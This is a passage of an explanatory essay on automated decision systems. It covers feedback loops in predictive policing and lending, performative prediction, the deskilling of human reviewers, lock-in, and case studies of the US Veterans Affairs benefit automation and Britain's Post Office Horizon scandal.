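The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when Semsar and colleagues used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when they used all recorded crimes. A feedback loop can amplify whatever imbalance the records contain, so another city cannot infer from the Oakland result which residents its own system will target. The Baltimore simulation is limited because it treats the police database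 as a complete list of crimes and assumes that residents report the same proportion of crimes in every neighbourhood.

Neither the urn model nor the Baltimore simulation allows for patrols that prevent crime. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by an average of 7.4% at typical patrol levels on days assigned to the algorithm and 3.5% on days assigned to analysts, though the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. If patrols deter burglars, residents of the patrolled area report fewer burglaries and the next forecast sends patrols elsewhere, which creates a balancing loop. The same software could plausibly produce a balancing loop for burglary and a reinforcing one for drug possession.

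### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Such a prediction can be self-defeating, like Merton's, or self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates both with hospital models. One model predicts which patients are likely to die. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient with a high score, she may die as a result, and the records will show an accurate prediction. Another model predicts which discharged patients will soon return to hospital. If nurses follow up the high-risk patients and keep them well, the records will show false alarms. A hospital that judged the models by accuracy alone might keep the first and scrap the second.

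Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such cases. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model θ, and ℓ for a measure of its error. Three definitions follow:

- Performative risk is a model's average error on the data that its own use produces. In symbols, PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).
- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that this one produces. Retraining on those data gives back the same model.
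- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all, with each candidate judged on the data that it would itself produce.

A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. To be optimal, it must do at least as well on that data as any other model would on the data produced by that other model's use. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a model can meet one condition without meeting the other, though the example is easier to follow when restated as a loan.

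Suppose a bank has equal numbers of riskier and safer applicants. If it treated them all alike, 70% of the riskier ones and 30% of the safer ones would default. The bank's model predicts a default rate of 50% plus θ for the riskier group and 50% minus θ for the safer one. The bank sets interest rates based on these predictions, so the predictions affect defaults. Each percentage point the model adds to the riskier group's predicted rate raises the group's actual rate by a quarter of a point. In the notation of the original example, μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.25.

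The bank trains its first model on old data and gets θ = 0.2, which predicts that 70% of the riskier group will default. It raises that group's interest rates, and 75% of the group defaults. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.25, which pushes defaults up again, and the next round gives θ = 0.2625. Repeated retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267, while the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.4.

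| Model | Predicted default rate, riskier group | Actual default rate, riskier group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone (θ = 0) | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| First model (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable model (θ ≈ 0.267) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal model (θ = 0.4) | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

At the stable point, predictions match outcomes exactly, so an auditor who compared them would find the model perfectly calibrated. Yet nearly seven in every 100 riskier applicants default only because of the interest rates the model led the bank to charge. The auditor could not detect this from the total number of defaults either, because the safer group gets cheaper loans and defaults less, which keeps the overall rate at 50% throughout.

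The optimal model has the lowest error, but it exaggerates the riskier group's default rate by ten percentage points, which drives still more of that group into default. Its error is lower because outcomes that occur 80% or 20% of the time are easier to predict than those that occur closer to half the time. A bank may have good reasons to charge riskier borrowers more, but it cannot use accuracy to determine whether doing so is harmless. It needs to know how many people would have defaulted without the prediction, which it can estimate with a randomised rollout or a comparison group.

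### When retraining settles down

In the loan example, each round of retraining removes three-quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model whenever ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change. The minimum curvature of the error is γ, so a larger γ means that error rises more steeply away from the best model. Roughly, retraining settles if people react weakly enough to the model and the error has a clear minimum. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

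A cutoff can produce such a failure. Suppose a school offers tutoring to all its pupils if their predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50%, and that pupils stay if they get tutoring and leave if they don't. After a year of tutoring, the retrained model predicts a risk of 0%, so the school cancels the tutoring and everybody leaves. The next model predicts 100%, so the tutoring returns and everybody stays. If the model is always retrained on the latest year's data, its predictions alternate between 0% and 100% forever. No single model is stable, because every prediction leads the school to a decision that makes the prediction wrong.

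In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved that online algorithms, which update a model repeatedly as new data arrive, can lead to stability however strongly people react. An online algorithm has "no regret" if its average error over time approaches that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. If an institution keeps all the models that a no-regret algorithm has produced and picks one at random for each decision, this mixture becomes stable as the number of models grows. The reason is that having no regret means no fixed model would have done much better on the data these models produced. In the school example, retraining on all past years instead of only the latest one brings the prediction ever closer to 50%.

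The theorem does not cover an institution that uses its newest model, as most presumably do. A benefits agency would also have trouble explaining to a claimant why it had picked the model for her case at random from its old ones.

Farina and Perdomo write that common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops, which seems to contradict the urn model. The disagreement is mostly about what "runaway" means. Farina and Perdomo call a loop runaway if the institution keeps having reason to change its model as new data arrive, while Ensign and colleagues call it runaway if patrols end up far out of proportion to the true crime rates. Once every patrol goes to B, all the discovered crimes come from B, so retraining changes nothing and the allocation is stable but badly wrong. Farina and Perdomo also note that in the worst cases a stable model can have the highest possible performative risk.

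### People who adapt

People also change their behaviour to get a better decision. If a college publishes its admission rule, one applicant may study harder and arrive better prepared, while another may take a course in test technique that raises only her score. Pagan and colleagues class the first response as a change in the individual and the second as a change in the features, though the college may see the same improvement in both applicants. Similarly, loan applicants can open several credit lines to look more reliable without being any better able to repay.

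Perdomo and colleagues treat this behaviour as a special case of performative prediction. In their simulation, an applicant gains in proportion to the fall in her risk score and loses in proportion to the square of the change she makes to her record. She does best by shifting each feature she can alter by ε times its weight in the model. If the bank doubles the weight on open credit lines, applicants manipulate them twice as much. When this response is weak enough, retraining brings the bank close to the model it would have chosen if it had foreseen everyone's reactions.

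The credit records in this simulation were real but the applicants' behaviour was assumed, so the simulation cannot show how common such manipulation is. It also lets everyone adapt equally easily. In practice, people with money or good advice can probably adapt more, and the bank would then mistake their advantages for reliability. Keeping the rule secret makes manipulation harder, but also makes it harder for honest applicants to understand and challenge a refusal.

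Adaptation can mislead inspectors too. Pagan and colleagues describe an agency with too few inspectors to cover all its sites. Violations fall at the sites it inspects and rise at those it ignores. From its records, the agency might then conclude that it should move inspectors away from the sites where they are preventing violations.

### Which mistakes correct themselves

Some feedback loops correct errors without intervention. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a platform recommends an item to two groups of users who are equally interested in it, but its records at first understate the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform keeps collecting clicks from the users it misjudged, and these update its records until the gap disappears. In another simulation, users who do not get the recommendation leave, so the platform stops collecting information about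 them. The newcomers who replace them tend to resemble those who stayed, and a group that is less interested on average falls from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89.

A bank routinely learns about only one of the two kinds of mistake its lending model can make. If it lends to someone who cannot repay, it records the default and uses it to build the next version of the model. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, its records will never show that it was wrong. To find mistakes of the second kind, the bank has to lend to some of the people its model would reject, or employ staff who can recognise a good applicant without the score.

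## How staff lose the ability to check and take over

Loan officers learn to recognise good applicants by judging applicants, so they get little practice when their bank relies on a software score. Deskilling is the loss of a human ability through lack of practice after an institution automates a task. It can reinforce itself. When the software works well, staff decide fewer cases themselves. With less practice, they catch fewer of its mistakes and become less able to run the service without it, which gives managers more reason to rely on it.

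Checking and taking over require different abilities. A caseworker who checks automated decisions has to notice that one refusal among hundreds is wrong. If she takes over, she has to decide every case herself, probably at short notice and with a backlog.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers who saw human operators as unreliable would automate what they could and leave the operators the rest. The operators also had to monitor the computer and take over when it failed.

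Physical skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing back and forth. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary running. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

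Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

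The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge warned that plants depended on skills from that experience that later operators would not have. Human supervision may therefore look more dependable in an institution's first few years with a system than it will be later. She also thought that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

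### Pilots without the flight computer

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows pilots what control movements to make. Most of the 16 could still fly well by hand.

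The pilots had more trouble with the mental work. None of the 16 had kept up the older method of navigating by radio beacons, and when they had to use it, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew by hand while the computer navigated, their altitude errors on arrival averaged less than 1,000 feet. When the researchers secretly disabled the warning system for instrument failures and then made instruments fail, the pilots often struggled to recognise the faults.

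The pilots also reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew without either aid. Their performance on the mental tasks was associated with how much their minds wandered while the automation was on.

Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation and had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study cannot prove that automation caused the weaknesses. The results do fit a 1971 experiment they describe, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their memory for procedures and their ability to track the aircraft's position got significantly worse.

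Caseworkers rely almost entirely on the kind of skills that faded in pilots. They have to remember which checks they have done, keep track of a household's circumstances and notice when something does not fit. If the same pattern holds in offices, caseworkers are more vulnerable than pilots to losing their skills.

### Why human approval often fails

Many governments try to make automated decisions safe by requiring a person to approve them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others require officials to keep their discretion or to exercise "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require.

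Institutions can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by adding a token human step. Australia's system of job-seeker penalties included such a step, in which an official recorded each failure to meet a requirement before the software cancelled the payment.

Even an official with real authority may have automation bias, a tendency to defer to automated advice and examine the case less carefully. She may overlook a problem because the software gave no warning, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Green reports that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. Experts are susceptible too, and training reduces the bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which physicians trained to use AI were still misled by its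 mistakes.

Automation bias can affect even reviewers who have kept their skills, so practice alone will not fix it. But automation bias and skill loss probably make each other worse, since reviewers who doubt their own judgment have more reason to accept the computer's output.

Telling officials to override the software more often can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose the software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, which leaves 20, but she also wrongly overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38. The office now has 58 wrong decisions instead of 50. If better software makes only 10 mistakes, the same reviewer leaves four of them and adds about 40, for a total of about 44. She is as good at her job as before, but she has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions that she might wrongly overturn.

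These figures are invented, but American judges provide a real case. In several jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning does not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people more likely to trust a wrong recommendation.

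Green adds that a human approver gives managers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Human review sometimes works. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Some experiments got better results when people made a provisional decision before seeing the computer's suggestion. Green recommends that agencies test whether officials can catch a system's mistakes before the agencies adopt it, and then keep monitoring the officials' overrides. He would leave a decision entirely to people if it requires much discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. If the decision requires little discretion and the algorithm is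 reliable, he thinks too much human involvement could make the decision worse.

A reviewer is most likely to help when she has relevant information that the software lacks, such as what the applicant said on the phone. She also needs time to form her own view. An office that automates to save staff time will be tempted to cut both the phone calls and the time for review.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

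In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the exam. Hospitals record how often doctors find these growths, so researchers can measure whether doctors perform differently without the software after they have used it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without it. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this six-point fall.

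*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 doctors in Norway performed 5,013 procedures, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The trial found no significant loss of skill.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
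| Exposure before the final measurement | About 12 weeks | Averages of 181 procedures (experienced) and 93 (less experienced) |
| AI use during the final measurement | Continued in other procedures | Ended |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
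| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12). Less experienced: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the odds of finding something fell.

The Polish result has several possible explanations besides lost skill. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might be responsible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists other published objections. Patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

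The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. It found no significant loss, but it did not rule one out. For the experienced doctors, its interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a smaller version of the Polish effect is still possible. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but much of this rise comes from a change in who did the procedures. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. Adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, or almost no change. The group did 476 procedures in that phase, well short of the 688 the researchers had originally calculated they needed to reliably detect a five-point change.

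The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the software is gone. The last phase of their trial often covered 100 or more procedures per doctor, so the average may not have shown a brief dip at the start. The Polish measurement is more relevant to a hospital whose software fails unexpectedly, while the Norwegian trial is a better guide to the months after a planned withdrawal.

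Sánchez treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right. Neither study covers doctors who have relied on the software for ten years.

### Skills that never develop

Recruits who start work after automation may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors already had. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested learning with logic puzzles in which people put six objects in order. The 124 participants solved puzzles alone, then spent 20 minutes on more puzzles, and finally worked alone again. In the middle phase, a randomly chosen group had no help. The others could ask a simulated AI, which was always right, to reveal an object's position. They were split into two groups, and a correct solution earned them one point, minus 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other.

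All three groups improved between the first and last phases. People without help correctly placed 1.95 more objects per minute, compared with 1.66 more for those with expensive help and 1.32 more for those with cheap help. The difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups was only weakly significant (p < 0.10 in a one-sided test). By the end, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

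People learned more if they spent more of their time working on the puzzles before asking for help, but how often they asked did not predict how much they learned. The first finding is a correlation, since Wu and colleagues did not assign people to think for longer. The experiment also took only about an hour, so it provides little evidence about learning over a career.

Among people who had used the AI, performance with its help led to overestimates of how well they would do alone. An office that judges new caseworkers by their assisted work could overestimate them in the same way, and would find out only when the software stopped.

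### Models of fallback skill

Several economists and engineers have built mathematical models of how automation affects the people who must take over when it fails. The three below are theoretical, and none takes its parameters from the records of an institution that automated its decisions, so they can show how staff might lose skill but not how large the loss will be.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, consider a firm whose software does better work than its employee but sometimes fails. The employee's skill in the next period is

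s′ = s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

Here s is her current skill and α is the quality of the software's work, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The software fails with probability π, and h is how much of the work the firm still routes through her. The constants φ and γ set how fast she learns and forgets.

Her skill stays the same if h = γ/(φπ + γ). One of the paper's illustrations sets φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3. With those values, h has to be 57% if the software fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails only 5% of the time, because she then gets so little practice from failures. But rarer failures also give the firm less reason to pay for her practice.

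The model rests on the debatable assumption that employees who are further behind the software forget faster. Singh and colleagues also find that competition for workers can change the result, since a firm may offer skill-building work to attract good employees.

A weaker fallback does not necessarily make the whole service less reliable. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. It chooses how much practice to pay for, and it bears the full cost of the errors it misses. Their numerical illustration compares a basic checker with a much better one:

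| | Basic checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 0% |
| Errors found while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed during interruptions, on average | 23.0% | 41.3% |
| Errors missed overall | 15.0% | 8.8% |

The organisation with the better checker does far worse during interruptions but still misses fewer errors overall. This assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. Gan and Gan point out that a single system change might both disable the checker and introduce errors. By their figures, if the organisation kept the same amount of practice, the better checker would lead to more missed errors overall once more than about 40% of errors arrived during interruptions.

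An organisation also keeps less skill in reserve if other people bear the harm from its mistakes. In a version of the model with an intermediate checker, an organisation that bears all the harm finds 50% of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears 30% of it finds 23%. Welfare recipients bore much of the harm from Robodebt's errors, so the department had a weak financial reason to keep officers who could catch those errors.

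Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loop between skill and reliance directly. If H is human skill, D is the share of work delegated to the software, and a and b are the rates of learning and forgetting, then skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = a(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

People learn from the work they still do and forget in proportion to what they delegate. They delegate more when the software is better than they are, and more still when the people around them also delegate. So as their skill falls, they delegate more, which lowers their skill further.

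In this model, people can regain skill more slowly than they lose it, because they learn slowly when they have little skill to build on. Suppose a and b are both 0.1 a month. If people delegate everything, skill falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in about 22 months. If they then stop delegating entirely, skill takes about 43 months to return to 0.9.

That result depends on the two rates. Park and colleagues fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries and got a learning rate of 0.013 and a forgetting rate of 0.004. With those values, the same recovery takes only about 60% as long as the loss. They also estimated forgetting rates for four fields, each from a single result. One result came from the disputed Polish study, which they treated as a 21% loss of skill over 12 weeks. Nobody knows which rates would apply to a benefits office.

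### A hundred caseworkers

An institution can also lose skill because people leave. Suppose an agency has 100 caseworkers who can decide a claim unaided when it automates its decisions. If 10% of those remaining leave each year and the agency replaces none of them, it will have about 59 (100 × 0.9⁵) after five years and about 35 after ten. The agency dismisses nobody, and the departures don't look alarming in any single year.

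The caseworkers who remain are also out of practice. If each becomes 5% less productive at unaided work every year, the 35 left after ten years can do the work of about 21 of the original caseworkers.

Now suppose the agency wants its 100 caseworkers back. If recruits could learn the job from a one-year course that needed no experienced staff, it could hire everyone it needed at once and be close to full strength a year later. But much of the job consists of judgments that no manual records, so recruits have to learn it from people who can already do it. Say that one caseworker in five can be spared each year to train one recruit, and that 10% of the experienced staff still leave. The number then grows by only 10% a year:

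| Years without replacements | Caseworkers left | Years to return to about 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 6 |
| 10 | 35 | 11 |
| 15 | 21 | 17 |

Training also takes people away from claims. After ten years without replacements, seven of the 35 would spend the first year of rebuilding teaching, leaving 28 to decide claims. The agency could rebuild faster by assigning more trainers, but if the software had already stopped, applicants would wait longer for their money. It might do better to rehire former staff or borrow caseworkers from elsewhere, if it could find any, but there will be fewer to borrow when many agencies have automated the same work.

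Retraining staff after a failure is therefore no substitute for having enough capable staff when it happens. Gan and Gan calculate the reserve needed by an organisation that loses 10% of its capability each period and whose new training first helps after four periods. To avoid falling below its minimum capability before then, it must start with about 1.37 times that minimum (1/0.9³). An agency in this position that needs at least 50 capable caseworkers would have to keep 69.

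### Which skills are worth keeping

People have always let skills lapse when a tool made them unnecessary, and usually they were right to. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be partly because healthier people use more technology. Keeping 69 caseworkers in practice costs money that an agency could spend on its clients, and caseworkers made many mistakes when they worked unaided.

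The objection is a good argument against preserving every skill. A benefits office doesn't need staff who can do long division, for example. An institution may also need few or no people in reserve if it has an independent second system, can bring in outside experts quickly, or can safely stop the service while it repairs the system, as Australia did with its payment cancellations.

But calculators are a poor guide to decisions that require judgment. A calculator gets its sums right, and its user still decides which sum to do. Software that rules on claims also decides which facts matter and what counts as a reasonable expense. If caseworkers lose the ability to make those judgments, they cannot tell when the software has made them badly.

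An agency could safely let its staff forget how to calculate a benefit by hand if they can look up the formula. It has much more reason to keep people who can question an applicant, recognise an unusual case and decide it without the software's answer. Some of them could stay in practice by doing drills or handling a share of live cases. The agency would have to decide which skills to keep before the people who have them leave.

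## What makes an automated process expensive to withdraw

An agency could find its software expensive to withdraw even if it had kept all its skilled caseworkers. It may have signed a long contract, spent the money it expected to save, connected other programs to the software and rewritten its rules to match. Each commitment also makes others more likely. For example, once software handles half an office's claims, using it for the other half is usually cheaper than running two methods side by side.

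### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if each new user makes it more valuable to later ones. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled the consequences in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them also gain from earlier adoptions. Someone who prefers B gets a + s·n_A if she chooses A and b + s·n_B if she chooses B. Here b is greater than a, n_A and n_B count the earlier adopters of each technology, and s is the value that each of them adds. She therefore chooses A, against her own preference, once

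n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s

From then on everybody chooses A, which Arthur called lock-in. He proved that one technology is certain to win eventually, and that which one wins depends on the random order in which adopters arrive.

Suppose benefits offices are choosing between two programs. City offices get 10 points of value from A and 7 from B, and rural offices get the reverse. Each program is worth one more point for every other office already using it, because offices can share training and fixes. As long as neither program leads by more than three offices, each office picks its favourite. When A leads by four, a rural office gets one point more from A than from B, so it picks A, and so does every office after it. On average, one of the programs reaches a four-office lead after 16 choices.

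The subsidy needed to change course then keeps rising. When A first leads by four, just over one point would bring the next rural office back to B. After another 30 offices have chosen A, the lead is 34 and the subsidy has to exceed 31 points.

A better product may not be enough to end the lock-in either. Suppose 40 offices use A and six use B, and B's maker improves it by 15 points. A city office gets 49 points from A and would get 28 if it moved to B alone. If all 46 offices used B, it would get 67. Every office would gain from a joint move, but no office using A has a reason to go first.

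The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that people rarely stay trapped with an inferior technology, because the owner of a better one can profit by helping them switch. This works best where rivals compete for customers who can leave. But a benefits agency's current supplier may own the code and records that a rival would need, and claimants cannot switch to another agency.

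When Arthur's model is applied to a single institution, the adopters are its departments, forms and connected programs. The model explains why withdrawing software can become harder even if the software never improves, though it does not describe any particular agency.

### How institutions tie themselves to software

Contracts are the most visible reason an automated process is expensive to withdraw. Indiana hired a company to automate its welfare system, but the system did not work as promised, and thousands of people were denied food stamps, health insurance and other benefits. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company still expected Indiana to keep to the contract, and that the two sides ended up in a long and expensive court fight.

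A customer can still depend on a supplier's knowledge after their contract ends. The Stack reports that the Post Office, the state-owned company that runs Britain's post offices, hired the consultancy Accenture without competing bids to support its back-office systems from April 2026 to June 2029. The Post Office said that only Accenture could do the work while keeping the services running safely until another supplier could take over. It therefore had to pay Accenture, its existing supplier, while it prepared to seek bids from possible replacements.

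Automated processes are also expensive to withdraw because governments often budget for the savings before the software has produced any. Robodebt's expected savings were already in the budget, for example, so stopping the scheme would have left a shortfall. A single agency can face the same problem. If it replaces caseworkers who cost £5 million a year with software that costs £2 million, its finance ministry may cut its budget by the difference. To go back, the agency would have to pay for both during the changeover, at £7 million a year, from a budget of £2 million.

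Other programs may also come to rely on the software's output. If a payment program, a fraud check and a national statistics return all read the same decision code, caseworkers who take the decisions back have to produce that code in the same format, or somebody has to rewrite all three programs. The agency may not know about every connection until it switches the software off and another program stops working.

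Rules can also change to suit the software, as they did with the Dutch traffic fines. If an agency later brings its officials back, it does not restore the old service, because the officials now work under rules designed for a computer.

### Survivors' benefits at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the families of veterans who die because of their military service. Since about 2020, software has granted some claims for this benefit without human involvement. It reads the application and death certificate, applies written rules, authorises the payment and writes the letter. It passes any claim it cannot grant to staff in Philadelphia.

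*Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2026) covers an estimated 8,119 grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. The inspectors examined a sample of 160 and found that the evidence supported most of the awards. But they estimated that at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect.

Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence and left out other evidence the software had considered, such as proof of marriage. At least 7,000 letters also omitted "favorable findings", which are facts the department has accepted, such as a link between the death and military service. These findings bind officials who handle the claim later, unless there is a clear error. A widow whose letter omits them may not know she can rely on them.

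Nine of the 160 decisions led to improper payments, some too high and some too low. The inspectors reported a deliberately cautious estimate that at least 2% of all the decisions had such errors, worth at least US$2.7 million. The central estimates are about 5% and US$6.7 million, although nine cases are too few for a precise figure.

The department could have fixed the missing evidence early. In April 2020, when automation was just beginning, one of its analysts reported that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The responsible office decided it was enough for the letter to mention the application, and closed the report the same month. When the inspectors raised the matter again in 2025, the software had been sending out incomplete decisions for about five years.

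Quality checks were unlikely to find the problem. For claims decided by people, reviewers used a checklist that covered the summary of evidence, the research and the decision as a whole. Their checklist for automated claims mainly covered whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit, and it left out some of the legally required parts of the letter.

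The department's manual had also required a long explanation of each survivor-benefit decision, and at least 7,900 automated decisions lacked one. In March 2025, the same month the inspectors presented their findings, the department dropped the requirement for all survivor-benefit decisions, including those made by people. The timing does not establish why. Staff said that caseworkers had often written short explanations anyway, and the inspectors agreed that short ones may be fine in many cases. Caseworkers must still add detail when a case needs it, but the software cannot identify those cases. After the requirement was dropped, thousands of decisions a year no longer broke this part of the manual, even though the software had not changed.

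The Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of the department that runs the programme, replied that its automated decisions meet all legal requirements. It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not say whether they belong in the decision or the letter. It also questioned how the inspectors had treated deaths from high blood pressure, which they had deliberately oversampled. But it promised better letters and explanations after a move to new software, with a target date of 31 October 2026.

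It also agreed to revise the checklist, but said the two checklists would never be identical, because the one for people's work is meant to catch variation that software does not have. That lack of variation is a sensible reason to check fewer automated files, but not to leave legal requirements off their checklist. A reviewer who checked for those requirements in a single automated file could have found a defect that was in nearly all the automated files.

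Congress may not have known how far the automation went. A 2022 law asked the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to plan its new technology around several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA's Office of Inspector General found that neither the plan nor its 2024 supplement disclosed that software was granting some survivors' claims with no human involvement. The department's lawyers had advised that the principles were aspirations and did not prevent it from paying certain benefits automatically.

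Switching this system off would probably be manageable, because the grants in the review come to only about 32 per working day and the department still has staff who decide such claims. Correcting past errors would be harder, because each year at that volume adds about 8,000 decisions or letters that may need correcting. The department's reliance on automation is also likely to grow. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas 2026), testimony from the chief scientist of Congress's audit office, notes that VA reported 40 uses of AI in 2023 and 367 in December 2025. According to the testimony, generative AI is expected to be able to help with the preliminary assessment of disability claims, a much larger programme.

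### Horizon

Self-employed subpostmasters run many of Britain's post offices. From late 1999, a computer system called Horizon replaced their paper accounts, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales (2019). Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. Its figures largely determined whether a subpostmaster appeared to owe money, though it did not decide whom to prosecute.

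Unexplained shortfalls increased almost as soon as Horizon arrived. Subpostmasters had been able to trace a shortfall through their paper accounts but could not do so with Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained everything you need to know*. Their contract with the Post Office still made them responsible for shortfalls.

The law of evidence changed at about the same time. Since 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal court in England and Wales had needed to show that the computer had been working properly and that there was no reason to think improper use had made the record inaccurate. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement in 1997. As the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, courts have presumed since 2000 that a computer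 was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the computer may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

Subpostmasters had little chance of showing this. They could not examine Horizon's code, and neither could the Post Office, because its 1999 contract left ownership of the core software with the supplier, now part of Fujitsu. The BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon* reports that the Post Office accepted Fujitsu's assurances and prosecuted about 700 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015. Cases brought by other authorities bring the total to more than 900. The Court of Appeal overturned some of the convictions, and Parliament overturned others in 2024.

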